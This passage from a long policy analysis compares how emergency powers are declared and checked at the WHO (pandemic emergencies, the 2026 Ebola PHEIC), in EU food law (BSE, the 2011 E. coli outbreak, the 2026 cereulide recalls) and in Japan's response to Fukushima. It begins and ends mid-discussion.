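The amendments add a level above the PHEIC, called a "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC involving a communicable disease that has spread widely across several states, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also threaten to overwhelm their health systems and cause substantial social and economic disruption, and it must require a faster and more equitable international response involving the whole of government. Unlike phase 6, the definition covers a disease's consequences as well as its geographic spread. It also gives a legal meaning to the word "pandemic", which had prompted governments to act in March 2020. The Director-General still makes the decision, by the same procedure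 as for a PHEIC.

The rest of the package mostly concerns capacity. States must name an authority to implement the Regulations, and a new committee of states oversees implementation but has no power to punish. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) calls the improvements significant and credits them with improving threat detection and access to finance and medical supplies.

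Some states had asked for much more. One proposal would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations, and another would have committed states to following them, but both were dropped during the negotiations.

Amendments to the Regulations bind every state that does not reject them in time. States had ten months to reject the 2024 amendments, which took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. The United States and Italy rejected them that July. In Canada they came into force on 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet that opposes the new treaty.

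The WHO Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. The Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 but left an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that manufacturers develop with them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex.

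Article 22 of the agreement gives the WHO Secretariat no authority to direct a country's laws or policies. The WHO cannot require a country to "impose vaccination mandates" or "implement lockdowns", according to the text quoted by Rebel News. The clause responds to a widespread fear during the negotiations that the treaty would let the WHO order people to stay at home.

### The sovereignty objection

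No text, old or new, lets the WHO close a school in Ohio or a border in Italy, so the crude form of the objection is wrong. Governments also freely disregarded its advice when they restricted travel in 2020. A more careful critic would look at the WHO's practical authority. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, who are not hostile to the WHO, say that a strictly legal approach to its powers is insufficient. In the research they draw on, an organisation also has power when it can classify events and fix what facts mean, because states then base their own decisions on the result. The declaration of Phase 6 affected vaccine budgets in this way in 2009. An unelected official who picks her own advisers can therefore impose heavy costs on a country without ordering it to do anything.

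The US government made a similar argument when it rejected the amendments. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the amendments' terms vague and broad, and said they risked producing responses focused on political aims such as solidarity rather than quick and effective action.

Defenders of the WHO can reply that the governments of 2009 chose to write phase 6 into their contracts and could have chosen another trigger. They can add that a virus restricts a country's choices far more than advice does, and that every government gains from learning early about an outbreak abroad. These points seem right, but they are a better reply to the claim that the WHO takes decisions away from governments than to the claim that nobody can hold it to account for a bad decision. Inquiries such as those of 2010, 2011 and 2015 are the main check on the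 Director-General, and they can embarrass the WHO but not overrule it.

Part of the complaint is about national governments rather than the WHO. Rebel News objects that Canada could join the agreement without a vote in Parliament. Under Canadian policy, the government lays a signed treaty before the House of Commons for at least 21 sitting days, during which members may debate it, and the cabinet then decides whether to join. The objection is a fair democratic worry, but it concerns how Canada makes treaties on any subject, not just health.

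### 2026: a withdrawal, a stalled annex and a new Ebola emergency

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the US, long the WHO's largest funder, to withdraw from the organization. He cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states and the size of American payments. According to the US government, the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

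The remaining members have struggled to finish the annex, which the Assembly was due to approve in May 2026. On 1 May, the negotiators asked for more time, with May 2027 as the new target (WHO, 2026). Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that all member states backed the extension. In September, delegates were still discussing basic parts of the scheme, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account by the advocacy group Third World Network (Ramakrishnan, 2026). These included what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases take part, what counts as a pathogen "with pandemic potential", and whom an advisory group would report to.

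A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with progress but no final text. An Agence France-Presse report published by Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), says negotiators planned three more rounds between January and March 2027. Tedros told them the real deadline was the next pandemic.

By then a large epidemic, though not a pandemic, was already under way. On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the DRC and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records his finding that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for the new, higher level. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. Three days later the DRC had 51 confirmed cases, almost 600 suspected cases and 139 suspected deaths.

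It was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee, Tedros said in remarks that WHO (2026) published. He consulted both countries' health ministers and then relied on Article 12. He needed no new power, because since 2005 that article has let the Director-General declare an emergency with the affected state's agreement and then ask the committee what to recommend. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, so declaring first had saved two days with no drawback. If it had disagreed, its members would have had to contradict a public alarm already in force, which is harder than advising against one in private.

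The temporary recommendations followed on 22 May. In *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), WHO asks the affected countries to screen departing travellers, follow every contact of a patient for 21 days and consider postponing mass gatherings. It asks other countries not to suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers from the affected states, and to report any travel measures they take. All states are to report quarterly on how they are carrying out the recommendations. Governments still made the decisions. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, for example, postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people.

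The epidemic continued despite a fast declaration. The WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, with active transmission in 48 health zones of the DRC. Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases. The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it, and the WHO names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. On 18 November Tedros followed the committee's advice and kept the PHEIC in force, and later that month the WHO (2026) issued updated recommendations.

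The organisation of the response shows what remained of the post-2014 reforms. This time the UN did not sideline the WHO. In a joint statement reproduced in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the agencies say they are supporting government leadership, with the WHO directing the technical health response. The WHO jointly leads the continental support team with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency. But by 20 May Tedros had released US$3.9 million from the contingency fund, a small sum for an epidemic of this kind.

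### Ratchet, rollback or both

The answer differs among the five powers. The power to declare an emergency has grown and has not been cut back. It survived the backlash over swine flu, Tedros used it against his committee's majority in 2022 and ahead of his committee in 2026, and the states added a higher level of emergency. Making that change by treaty was better than relying on a precedent set in a crisis. But the states consented by staying silent, which is a weak form of the democratic approval that Kreuder-Sonnen thinks a permanent transfer of authority needs.

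The WHO has never had the power to order measures. States used Article 22 to refuse it that power in advance, so the article is not strictly a rollback. The clearest rollback since 2009 is the WHO's loss of secrecy, which has probably strengthened it, because a declaration is easier to defend when outsiders know who advised on it.

The two trends may conflict in the Pandemic Agreement, which gives the Secretariat no power to issue orders but would make its power to declare an emergency more consequential. Under Article 12, legally binding contracts would commit each participating manufacturer to aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its output of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The Director-General decides when a pandemic emergency exists. If the agreement takes effect, his declaration would therefore trigger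 commercial obligations, as phase 6 did, although manufacturers would owe doses this time, rather than governments owing money. If a future pandemic emergency turned out to be mild, the dispute of 2010 could easily recur, with manufacturers also complaining.

The American withdrawal fits neither category well. In Kreuder-Sonnen's account, opponents of a power stay inside the organisation and argue for limits, and a leap in authority needs the consent of the most powerful states. Yet the amendments took effect without the United States, and Tedros declared an emergency four months after it left. These events do not refute him, because using a power already in a treaty is not a leap, but they suggest that an organisation can keep using a power that has a legal basis even after its most powerful founding member leaves. The withdrawal left the Director-General's powers towards the remaining members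 unchanged, and the United States can no longer vote on whether to limit them.

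## European food safety from mad cow disease to the 2011 E. coli outbreak

At the WHO, the same official judges how serious an outbreak is and decides whether to declare an emergency, but EU food law gives the scientific judgement to one body and the decision to others. The EU adopted this division in 2002, after mad cow disease had discredited both the scientists who advised the European Commission and the officials who relied on them.

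### BSE and the export ban of 1996

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread through feed containing the remains of infected animals. British vets identified it in 1986. For years British ministers assured the public that beef was safe, citing expert advice that the risk to people was remote. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that the government's scientific advisers had studied ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease, in unusually young patients. The advisers thought exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation.

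The same day, Britain announced tighter rules on older cattle and on animal feed. Other member states banned British beef on their own, and on 22 March the Commission consulted its Scientific Veterinary Committee. According to the EU Court of Justice's later account, the committee said the data did not prove that BSE could pass to humans. It recommended measures close to the British ones, and no export ban.

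The Commission imposed an export ban anyway on 27 March. Britain could no longer sell live cattle, beef or most cattle products to any other country. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 March 1996 on emergency measures* (1996) gives partly scientific and partly political reasons: nobody could exclude a risk to humans, and the uncertainty had caused "serious concern among consumers". The Commission called the ban temporary but set no end date, and promised only to review it after an inspection and more scientific work. The Standing Veterinary Committee, which consisted of member states' representatives rather than independent experts, had approved the ban.

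Britain and its farmers challenged the ban in court. The British government argued that the Commission's real aim was to calm the beef market. In *Case C-157/96* (1998), which the farmers' union had started, the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had not misused its powers and that the ban was not disproportionate. It held that when a risk to health is uncertain, the EU may act before the risk is fully apparent. The Commission could therefore go further than its scientists had recommended, at least to be more cautious.

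Britain also tried political pressure. In May 1996, after other governments had refused to relax the ban on by-products such as gelatine and tallow, the prime minister, John Major, announced that Britain would block EU decisions that needed unanimity. British ministers vetoed more than 70 measures in about a month, including some that Britain supported. In an answer to the House of Lords, printed in Hansard's *HL Deb 14 June 1996 vol 572 cc185-6WA* (1996), the government described the ban as made "in purported exercise" of the Commission's powers. The vetoes ended at a summit in Florence in June, where leaders agreed on a plan to lift the ban in stages as Britain met conditions, but set no timetable. Britain could hold up unrelated business, but it could not veto the ban itself because keeping it in place did not require unanimity.

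### What the European Parliament found

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in July 1996, which reported in February 1997. According to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, the committee's main conclusion was that the member states and the EU institutions shared responsibility. Manuel Medina Ortega, the Spanish member who drafted the report, criticised the Commission for failing to take the necessary measures and for threatening to sue governments that had tried to restrict British beef themselves. A leaked draft described in European Voice (1997) listed 12 areas of British negligence and accused the Commission of apparently putting the beef market ahead of public safety.

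Britain's agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, rejected charges that Britain had failed to enforce its feed rules and had "blackmailed" the EU by blocking its business, The Independent reported. The final report did not allege a deliberate cover-up, according to The Independent's *EU to seek pounds 1bn refund from Britain over BSE crisis*, but it ordered the Commission to overhaul the expert committees it relied on.

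Those committees had been vulnerable to influence. An opinion piece, Just Food's *UK caused BSE fiasco says EU Parliament*, cites the inquiry as finding that five of the nine members of the Scientific Veterinary Committee were British. The chairman was usually British too, as was the Commission official who took the minutes. During the hearings, an official working with the inquiry alleged that the Commission had changed the committee's membership after someone submitted a controversial note (European Sources Online). The number of British members has an innocent explanation, since nearly all the cases were in Britain and so were most of the people who had studied them. The allegation about the note is more damaging, but it came from one unnamed official before the inquiry had finished.

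Ray MacSharry, agriculture commissioner in the early years of the epidemic, rejected the findings. In the Irish Times article *All the BSE actions were backed by Commission*, he said the Commission had always followed the Scientific Veterinary Committee's advice. He may well have been right, but that is a weak defence if the officials who followed the advice could also influence who gave it. This defence also lets ministers and experts blame each other when the advice turns out badly.

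The Parliament gave the Commission until the end of 1997 to reform or face a vote of censure, which could have removed all the commissioners. The Irish Times' *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism* reports that the Commission opened up its secretive scientific committees and announced 100 more inspectors. It also moved the committees out of the departments that wrote farm and industry policy. In June 1997 it created a Scientific Steering Committee to oversee scientific work on BSE.

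Better advice did not always lead to quicker decisions. In 1997 the Commission decided to ban the riskiest cattle tissues, such as brain and spinal cord, from food and feed throughout the EU. The member states repeatedly postponed the measure, and it took effect only in October 2000. The European Court of Auditors (2001) described the delays in a separate annex to its report on BSE.

### Two scientific opinions on British beef

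The Commission allowed Britain to resume beef exports from 1 August 1999 under certain conditions. Each animal had to be between six and 30 months old at slaughter and traceable throughout its life. Its mother had to survive at least six months after the birth without developing BSE. The age limit mattered because infected cattle usually become ill, and highly infectious, only when they are older.

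France kept its ban and referred the matter to its new food safety agency, AFSSA. According to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v France (Agriculture)* (2001), AFSSA advised on 30 September that cattle might catch BSE in some way other than from feed or their mothers. The disease takes years to develop, so no data could yet confirm that the export conditions screened out infected animals.

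The Commission asked the Scientific Steering Committee whether this changed anything. A specialist subgroup met twice and failed to agree. At the end of October the full committee concluded that it had no reason to revise its opinion. It noted that BSE cases in Britain were still falling, with no sign of a new route of infection. It also judged that if Britain followed the rules strictly, its exported beef was at least as safe as beef from other member states.

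The two bodies disagreed more about what had to be proved than about the data. AFSSA wanted evidence that the scheme worked, while the steering committee wanted evidence that it didn't. Falling case numbers made a large unknown route of infection unlikely but did not rule out a small one. Deciding how much proof to require before reopening a trade is risk management, but each committee made that decision in what it presented as a scientific opinion.

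In November France, Britain and the Commission reached an understanding on tracing and testing, and France sent it to AFSSA. On 6 December the agency replied that some risks were "plausible but not currently quantifiable". It described how the new controls might help "should the French authorities decide to lift the ban", but did not tell the government to keep the ban. Two days later the prime minister's office cited the opinion and announced that France could not lift it. French law required ministers to consult AFSSA but left the decision to them, and the ambiguous opinion made their decision easier to defend.

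The Commission sued, and in December 2001 the Court ruled largely in its favour. France had missed its chance to challenge the Commission's decision directly, so it could not defend its disobedience by arguing that the decision was unsafe, and the Court did not decide which scientists were right. The Court did accept that EU law had not ensured that buyers could identify British beef once another country had cut or repackaged it. It therefore found a breach only for correctly labelled beef, and only after 30 December 1999. It ordered France to pay two thirds of the costs and the Commission the rest.

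France then kept its ban for almost ten more months. European Sources Online's *BSE* (2002) describes how the dispute ended. In July 2002 the Commission asked the Court to fine France, with a possible penalty of €158,000 a day. On 20 September AFSSA announced that British imports would no longer make French consumers less safe, and on 2 October the government said it would lift the ban. France never paid a fine. The threat of one and the end of the French elections must both have helped, but ministers waited for their own agency's approval even after the EU's highest court had ruled against them.

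*Commission v France* left open how the EU should deal with such conflicts between scientific authorities. According to *Risk assessment in the European food safety regulation*, a study of the case, the judgment did not settle the problem of integrating science into EU decisions. Meanwhile, British beef exports had fallen from 274,000 tonnes a year before the 1996 ban to 500 tonnes a year after the 1999 reopening, according to European Sources Online.

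### Who holds which power under Regulation 178/2002

Six weeks after the French judgment, the EU adopted Regulation 178/2002, its general food law. The law keeps EFSA's advice separate from the political decision (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2021).

Several of EFSA's rules address what went wrong over BSE. Its panels consist of independent experts and record minority opinions. Commission officials may attend the meetings but "shall not seek to influence discussions". EFSA can publish an opinion on its own initiative, so the Commission cannot keep a subject off the agenda by not asking about it. The political overseers kept control of the budget and appointments to the management board, on which every member state has had a seat since 2022.

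Many parties can warn of unsafe food. A company that believes its food is unsafe must withdraw it and inform the authorities. Under Article 50, a member state, EFSA or the Commission must immediately report any serious risk from food through a rapid alert system, and the Commission passes the report to the whole network. EFSA receives every alert and can add scientific information.

EU food law has no equivalent of a PHEIC. Article 53 applies when a food is evidently likely to pose a serious risk that the member states concerned cannot contain satisfactorily. The Commission makes that finding and orders measures in the same decision. It can suspend sales, stop imports or set conditions. Normally it first needs the agreement of a committee of member states' representatives. In an emergency it can act alone after consulting the member state concerned, but the measure must then go through the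 committee procedure within ten working days.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen wanted one body to declare an emergency and another to choose the measures. The EU instead gave both powers to the Commission and took scientific assessment away from it. Their objection to concentrated power therefore still has some force here, although the committee of member states can overturn the Commission's measures within two weeks. Article 53 does not mention EFSA, so the Commission may act before EFSA has given any advice, which makes sense when people are already falling ill.

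Under Article 54, a government that wants emergency measures must first tell the Commission that they are needed. If the Commission does not act, the government may impose its own interim measures and keep them until the EU adopts common ones. The Court of Justice limited this right in 2017, in a case about Italy's ban on growing a genetically modified maize. It held that a government must meet the test of an evident and serious risk and cannot rely on precaution alone.

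When a crisis is too large or too complicated for these measures, the Commission must set up a crisis unit, in which EFSA takes part. The unit gathers information, identifies options and keeps the public informed, but it cannot issue orders.

The regulation is weaker on how emergencies end. Unlike the WHO's temporary recommendations, which lapse automatically, an Article 53 measure lasts until the Commission and the committee change it, unless they set an end date. The chapter on emergencies also does not assign anyone to review how the Commission, EFSA and the member states handled the emergency. Courts can judge whether a measure was legal, and the Parliament can hold an inquiry, as it did over BSE.

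Article 30 deals with conflicts like the one over British beef. EFSA must watch for scientific opinions that may contradict its own. If a national agency disagrees with it on a matter of substance, neither opinion automatically prevails, and the two must either resolve the difference or publish a joint document explaining the disputed points and the uncertainties in the data.

In 2023 EFSA sharply cut its estimate of the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed a figure 1,000 times as high. The two agencies could not agree and published a document explaining why. The EU later banned the chemical from most materials that touch food. A similar document in 1999 would probably not have reconciled AFSSA with the steering committee, but it might have shown the public that the dispute was largely about how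 much proof to require.

### When politicians may overrule their experts

The regulation requires decision-makers to take EFSA's opinions into account, along with other legitimate factors and the precautionary principle, but does not specify when they may reject an opinion. The EU's Court of First Instance set out a rule in September 2002, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*.

Farmers added virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to speed up growth. Denmark banned it in January 1998 because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that this use posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, still withdrew the EU authorisation. Pfizer argued that the ministers had no right to ignore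 their own experts.

The Court ruled against Pfizer. It held that a scientific committee's opinion does not bind the EU institutions, because experts have "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". But an institution cannot ban something because of a purely hypothetical risk, and if it departs from an opinion, it must give specific reasons of a "scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". The Council met this standard because it had relied on reports from other expert bodies, new Danish research and parts of the committee's own analysis.

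The rule leaves the decision with politicians but requires them to find their own experts before they can overrule the official ones. This gives EFSA considerable practical authority, because few governments can assemble a rival assessment during an emergency. It also helps prevent ministers from presenting a purely economic decision as a scientific one.

The ministers in the Pfizer case wanted to be more cautious than their experts, as the Commission had been over British beef in 1996. A government less cautious than its experts would probably find the standard harder to meet. It would need comparable evidence that a danger its experts had identified was acceptable, and the general duty to protect health would count against it.

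### The 2011 outbreak: cucumbers, then sprouts

In May 2011 hospitals in northern Germany began to admit adults with bloody diarrhoea, many of whom then developed kidney failure. The Robert Koch Institute (RKI), the federal public health agency, heard of a cluster in Hamburg on 19 May and sent a team the next day. The cause was O104:H4, a rare and dangerous strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. In interviews, patients were more likely than healthy people to report eating raw tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. On 25 May the RKI and BfR advised people not to eat these raw, particularly in northern Germany.

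The next day Hamburg's health minister, Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, announced that the city's hygiene institute had found dangerous *E. coli* on four cucumbers, three of them from Spain, and presented the cucumbers as a source of the outbreak. The bacteria produced the same kind of toxin as the outbreak strain, but the laboratory had not yet established that they belonged to that strain. Tests announced on 31 May showed that they did not.

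Germany had sent a warning about the Spanish cucumbers through the rapid alert system, and shops across Europe had stopped selling them. The Commission withdrew the alert on 1 June. On 2 June Russia banned fresh vegetables from the whole EU. Spanish exporters put their losses at about €200 million a week.

Hamburg had reason to act. EU law requires authorities to inform the public when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a risk from food, and cucumbers carrying toxin-producing *E. coli* are a risk whether or not they caused the outbreak. Patients were dying, and Prüfer-Storcks defended the announcement as a way to protect lives. But she could have withdrawn the contaminated cucumbers and said that tests for the outbreak strain were still under way. Linking them to the deaths before those tests were finished badly harmed Spanish growers and added little protection for consumers, who had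 already been advised not to eat raw cucumbers.

The true source was sprouts. Few patients had mentioned them, probably because people hardly notice a garnish. RKI investigators therefore studied groups of people who had eaten at the same restaurant. They used the guests' orders and the kitchen's recipes, rather than the guests' memories, to work out which ingredients each person had eaten. Guests who had been served sprouts were several times more likely to have fallen ill. Other officials traced dozens of clusters of illness through deliveries back to one sprout farm in Lower Saxony.

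Lower Saxony's agriculture minister, Gert Lindemann, named sprouts from the farm as the likely source on 5 June. The federal agencies confirmed the finding on 10 June and lifted their advice on tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. Like Hamburg, Lindemann had spoken before the federal agencies. He had no positive laboratory test, but he had records connecting the farm to many of the patients, while Hamburg's evidence was only a few contaminated cucumbers.

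EFSA played its most important role near the end of the outbreak. In late June people near Bordeaux fell ill with the same strain after eating sprouts that had not come from the German farm. A task force under EFSA compared the two supply chains and on 5 July identified a batch of fenugreek seeds from Egypt as the most likely common source. The next day the Commission ordered the seeds off the market and banned imports of certain Egyptian seeds and beans until the end of October. Nobody found the outbreak strain in the seeds, so the conclusion rests on tracing the supply chains.

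Germany counted 3,842 cases, including 855 with the kidney complication, and 53 deaths. New illnesses had peaked around 22 May, before the first federal advice about vegetables, so most victims had eaten the sprouts before anyone could have warned them. The EU later paid growers about €227 million in compensation, so taxpayers across the EU bore much of the cost of a mistake made in one German city.

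No single body was in charge of the response to the 2011 outbreak. German federal agencies, two state ministers and the European Commission's alert network all issued warnings, and none of them could delay another's. Nobody formally declared an emergency. German state and local authorities inspected farms, withdrew food and closed the sprout producer, while the Commission ordered only the measures on Egyptian seeds. The agencies that had issued advice also lifted it, and the Robert Koch Institute declared the outbreak over on 26 July.

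The Commission and the German agencies reviewed the outbreak, so they were partly reviewing themselves. Some useful reforms followed. In 2013 Germany shortened the deadline for local offices to report cases, and the EU introduced permanent rules on the hygiene, tracing and import of sprouts and seeds. These rules came from a crisis and outlasted it, but they are a reform rather than a ratchet because they went through ordinary procedures after the danger had passed.

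The separation between EFSA and the Commission worked well in July, when EFSA traced the seeds and the Commission banned them within a day. But it had no bearing on the costliest decision of the outbreak, a regional minister's announcement of a laboratory result before testing was complete. Regulation 178/2002 keeps politicians out of EFSA's panels, but it does not prevent such announcements.

### Cereulide in 2026: an agency's figure decides what comes off the shelf

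The infant-formula recalls of 2026 were a problem better suited to the same law. Companies had been recalling formula since December 2025 without a common safety limit. The Commission activated the network of national crisis coordinators that it had added to the EU's crisis plan in 2019, and they met on 28 January. EFSA's *Precautionary global recall of infant nutrition products* describes the Commission's request for scientific advice on the level "above which products should be recalled". The Commission wanted the assessment finished by 30 January.

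Eskes, Cortiñas-Abrahantes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rapid risk assessment on acute reference dose (ARfD) of cereulide in infants* how EFSA reached its figure. They searched the literature on 27 January and found 470 studies, of which they read 87 in full. The most useful was a 1995 experiment on Asian house shrews, which vomit readily. Researchers had given single doses of cereulide to four groups of five shrews. None vomited at 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, one did at 8, three at 16 and all five at 32.

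From these results EFSA estimated a cautious lower bound of 4.2 micrograms per kilogram for the dose that raises the risk of vomiting by 10 per cent. It divided this by 100, the usual allowance for differences between animals and humans and among humans. It then divided by three, the extra safety factor for young infants. The result, in micrograms per kilogram, was the published safe dose:

4.2 ÷ (100 × 3) = 0.014

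To turn a dose into a limit for formula, EFSA assumed that a young infant drinks up to 0.26 litres per kilogram of body weight in a day. Dividing the dose of 0.014 micrograms per kilogram by 0.26 gives a limit of about 0.054 micrograms per litre of prepared formula. Older babies drink less follow-on formula for their weight, so its limit is 0.1 micrograms per litre. Both limits depended largely on an experiment with 20 shrews and no untreated control group, as Eskes and colleagues point out. The large safety factors partly compensate for this weakness, and a better study could not have been done in three days.

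EFSA said its advice was meant to help the authorities decide when to withdraw products. France acted two days before EFSA published its assessment. In a press release, *Retraits et rappels de laits infantiles*, the Ministère de l'Agriculture said that EFSA had already favoured the lower dose. It told manufacturers to apply 0.014 immediately instead of 0.03, a figure based on Dutch research, and expected more recalls. Within days, two French companies, Popote and Vitagermine, withdrew five batches, according to HealthDay's *Baby formula pulled in Europe after new safety limits on harmful toxin*. The Cattle Site's *EU food safety body sets infant formula toxin limit* (2026) also attributes further French withdrawals to the new threshold.

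The Commission wrote to the member states on 30 January about how to apply EFSA's assessment, according to the European Commission's page on the incident. EFSA approved the assessment the same day and published it three days later. In 1999 a French agency's dissent had helped divide the European market for three years. This time France adopted EFSA's number early, and a common threshold was in place within about a week of the request.

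By the time of the assessment, six EU countries and the United Kingdom had reported infants with stomach or bowel symptoms after drinking formula, according to ECDC and EFSA's *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (2026). Vomiting and diarrhoea are common in babies, so the toxin may not have caused every case. Judicial authorities in one member state were investigating two deaths when the Commission used Article 53 on 24 February, about two months after the recalls began.

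The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/459* (2026), which the committee of member states had approved, covers arachidonic acid oil from China, the contaminated ingredient. Importers must provide test results and an official certificate, and border authorities must check half of all consignments. The Commission required that laboratories find no measurable cereulide in the oil, rather than deriving a permitted level from EFSA's safe dose. In doing so, it decided how much risk to accept from an ingredient in baby food.

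## Nuclear regulators after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

EFSA had three days to work out a safe dose of cereulide, but people managing a nuclear accident may have only hours. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If the cooling fails, the fuel melts and radioactive material can escape far beyond the plant. The operator's engineers know the reactor best, the regulator is supposed to check their work, and only a government can order a town to evacuate. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan's prime minister and his aides took over decisions that belonged to the engineers and the regulator. Since 2012, Japanese law has limited what a prime minister can order in a nuclear emergency.

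### Japan's system before the accident

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government and wrote guidelines.

Two official inquiries examined this system, and both reported in July 2012. Japan's parliament, the Diet, created an independent commission known as NAIIC, which interviewed 1,167 people. The cabinet appointed the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which interviewed 772, according to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012).

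The harsher of the two, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), calls the accident "manmade" and blames regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the agency that supervises it. The regulator, NISA, told operators that they need not plan for a complete loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. From 2006 both NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity, but NISA gave no specific instructions. TEPCO was supposed to finish checking the plant against new earthquake standards by June 2009, but decided on its own to take until January 2016. NISA had formal authority, but in practice TEPCO decided much of what the rules required and when.

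Japan's *Act on Special Measures for Responding to Nuclear Disasters* (1999), passed after an accident at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, set the rules for an emergency. The operator had to warn the government. The prime minister declared the emergency at METI's request, headed the national response and could order measures. He was supposed to delegate some of his powers to a headquarters near the plant. The Diet had to pass a special law after the Fukushima accident to set up a review independent of the government.

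### The prime minister's office takes over

On 11 March an earthquake cut the plant's outside power lines, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded its emergency generators. At about 17:42 the METI minister, Banri Kaieda, asked Prime Minister Naoto Kan to declare an emergency. Kan asked about the state of the reactors and the relevant law, and NISA's officials could not give him adequate answers. He then left for a meeting of party leaders and did not declare the emergency until 19:03. TEPCO later estimated that fuel damage in Unit 1 had begun at around 18:50.

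Kan alone had the power to declare the emergency, but the decision was still not quick. NAIIC found that he did not fully understand that the declaration had to come first because the rest of the response depended on it. The cabinet's inquiry agreed that he should have declared the emergency and asked for details afterwards.

The local headquarters failed as well, because the earthquake had left its building without power or working communications. NISA staff brought Prime Minister Kan's office a document delegating his powers, but never got his approval. According to the Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, local officials went ahead with evacuation measures, assuming the delegation was complete.

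Decisions moved to Prime Minister Naoto Kan and a small group on the fifth floor of his office. The group included ministers, TEPCO managers, NISA officials and Haruki Madarame, chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission. The government's crisis centre was in the basement, but its staff were busy with the earthquake and tsunami. Until 15 March, nobody on the fifth floor knew that TEPCO's head office had a live video link to the plant.

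The first dispute was over venting Unit 1, which meant releasing steam to lower the pressure around the reactor. Kan's office, the regulators and TEPCO agreed it was necessary. TEPCO told NISA it was preparing to vent, but NAIIC found no confirmation that NISA passed this on to Kan. He lost confidence in the company and flew to the plant on the morning of 12 March to question its superintendent, Masao Yoshida.

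The inquiries differ on how much harm the visit did. NAIIC found that it took up the time of staff who were trying to save the reactors and disrupted the chain of command. The Investigation Committee concluded that the visit apparently did not affect the venting, but asked why Kan had not sent someone else. Both findings can be true if the visit distracted staff without delaying the venting.

### Seawater and the question of withdrawal

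At about noon that day, Yoshida ordered preparations to pump seawater into Unit 1, and TEPCO's president approved, according to the company's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*. After a hydrogen explosion damaged the building, Kaieda ordered the injection at 17:55. Minutes later, Kan asked whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. Madarame did not rule it out, so Kan asked for further study. Shortly after 19:00, as pumping was starting, a TEPCO executive in the room telephoned Yoshida and urged him to stop.

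TEPCO's head office decided to suspend the injection. Yoshida, who was in charge of the plant, pretended to comply but kept pumping, as the company disclosed two months later. The best-known political intervention of the accident would have interrupted the cooling if he had obeyed.

Both inquiries say that Kan's office should have left such matters to TEPCO. The Investigation Committee said the government should step in only if the operator's response was inappropriate or inadequate. But it was just as critical of the specialists in the room, writing that "none of them assumed the job of an expert." None told Kan that leaving the reactor without water was plainly more dangerous than the risk he had asked about.

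The dispute over withdrawing staff came in the early hours of 15 March, as conditions at Unit 2 worsened. Kan's office thought TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, was asking to abandon the plant. At about 04:00 Kan summoned him and refused. According to the Investigation Committee, the group still believed the pressure in Unit 2 was dangerously high, although it had fallen far enough by about 01:00 to let water in.

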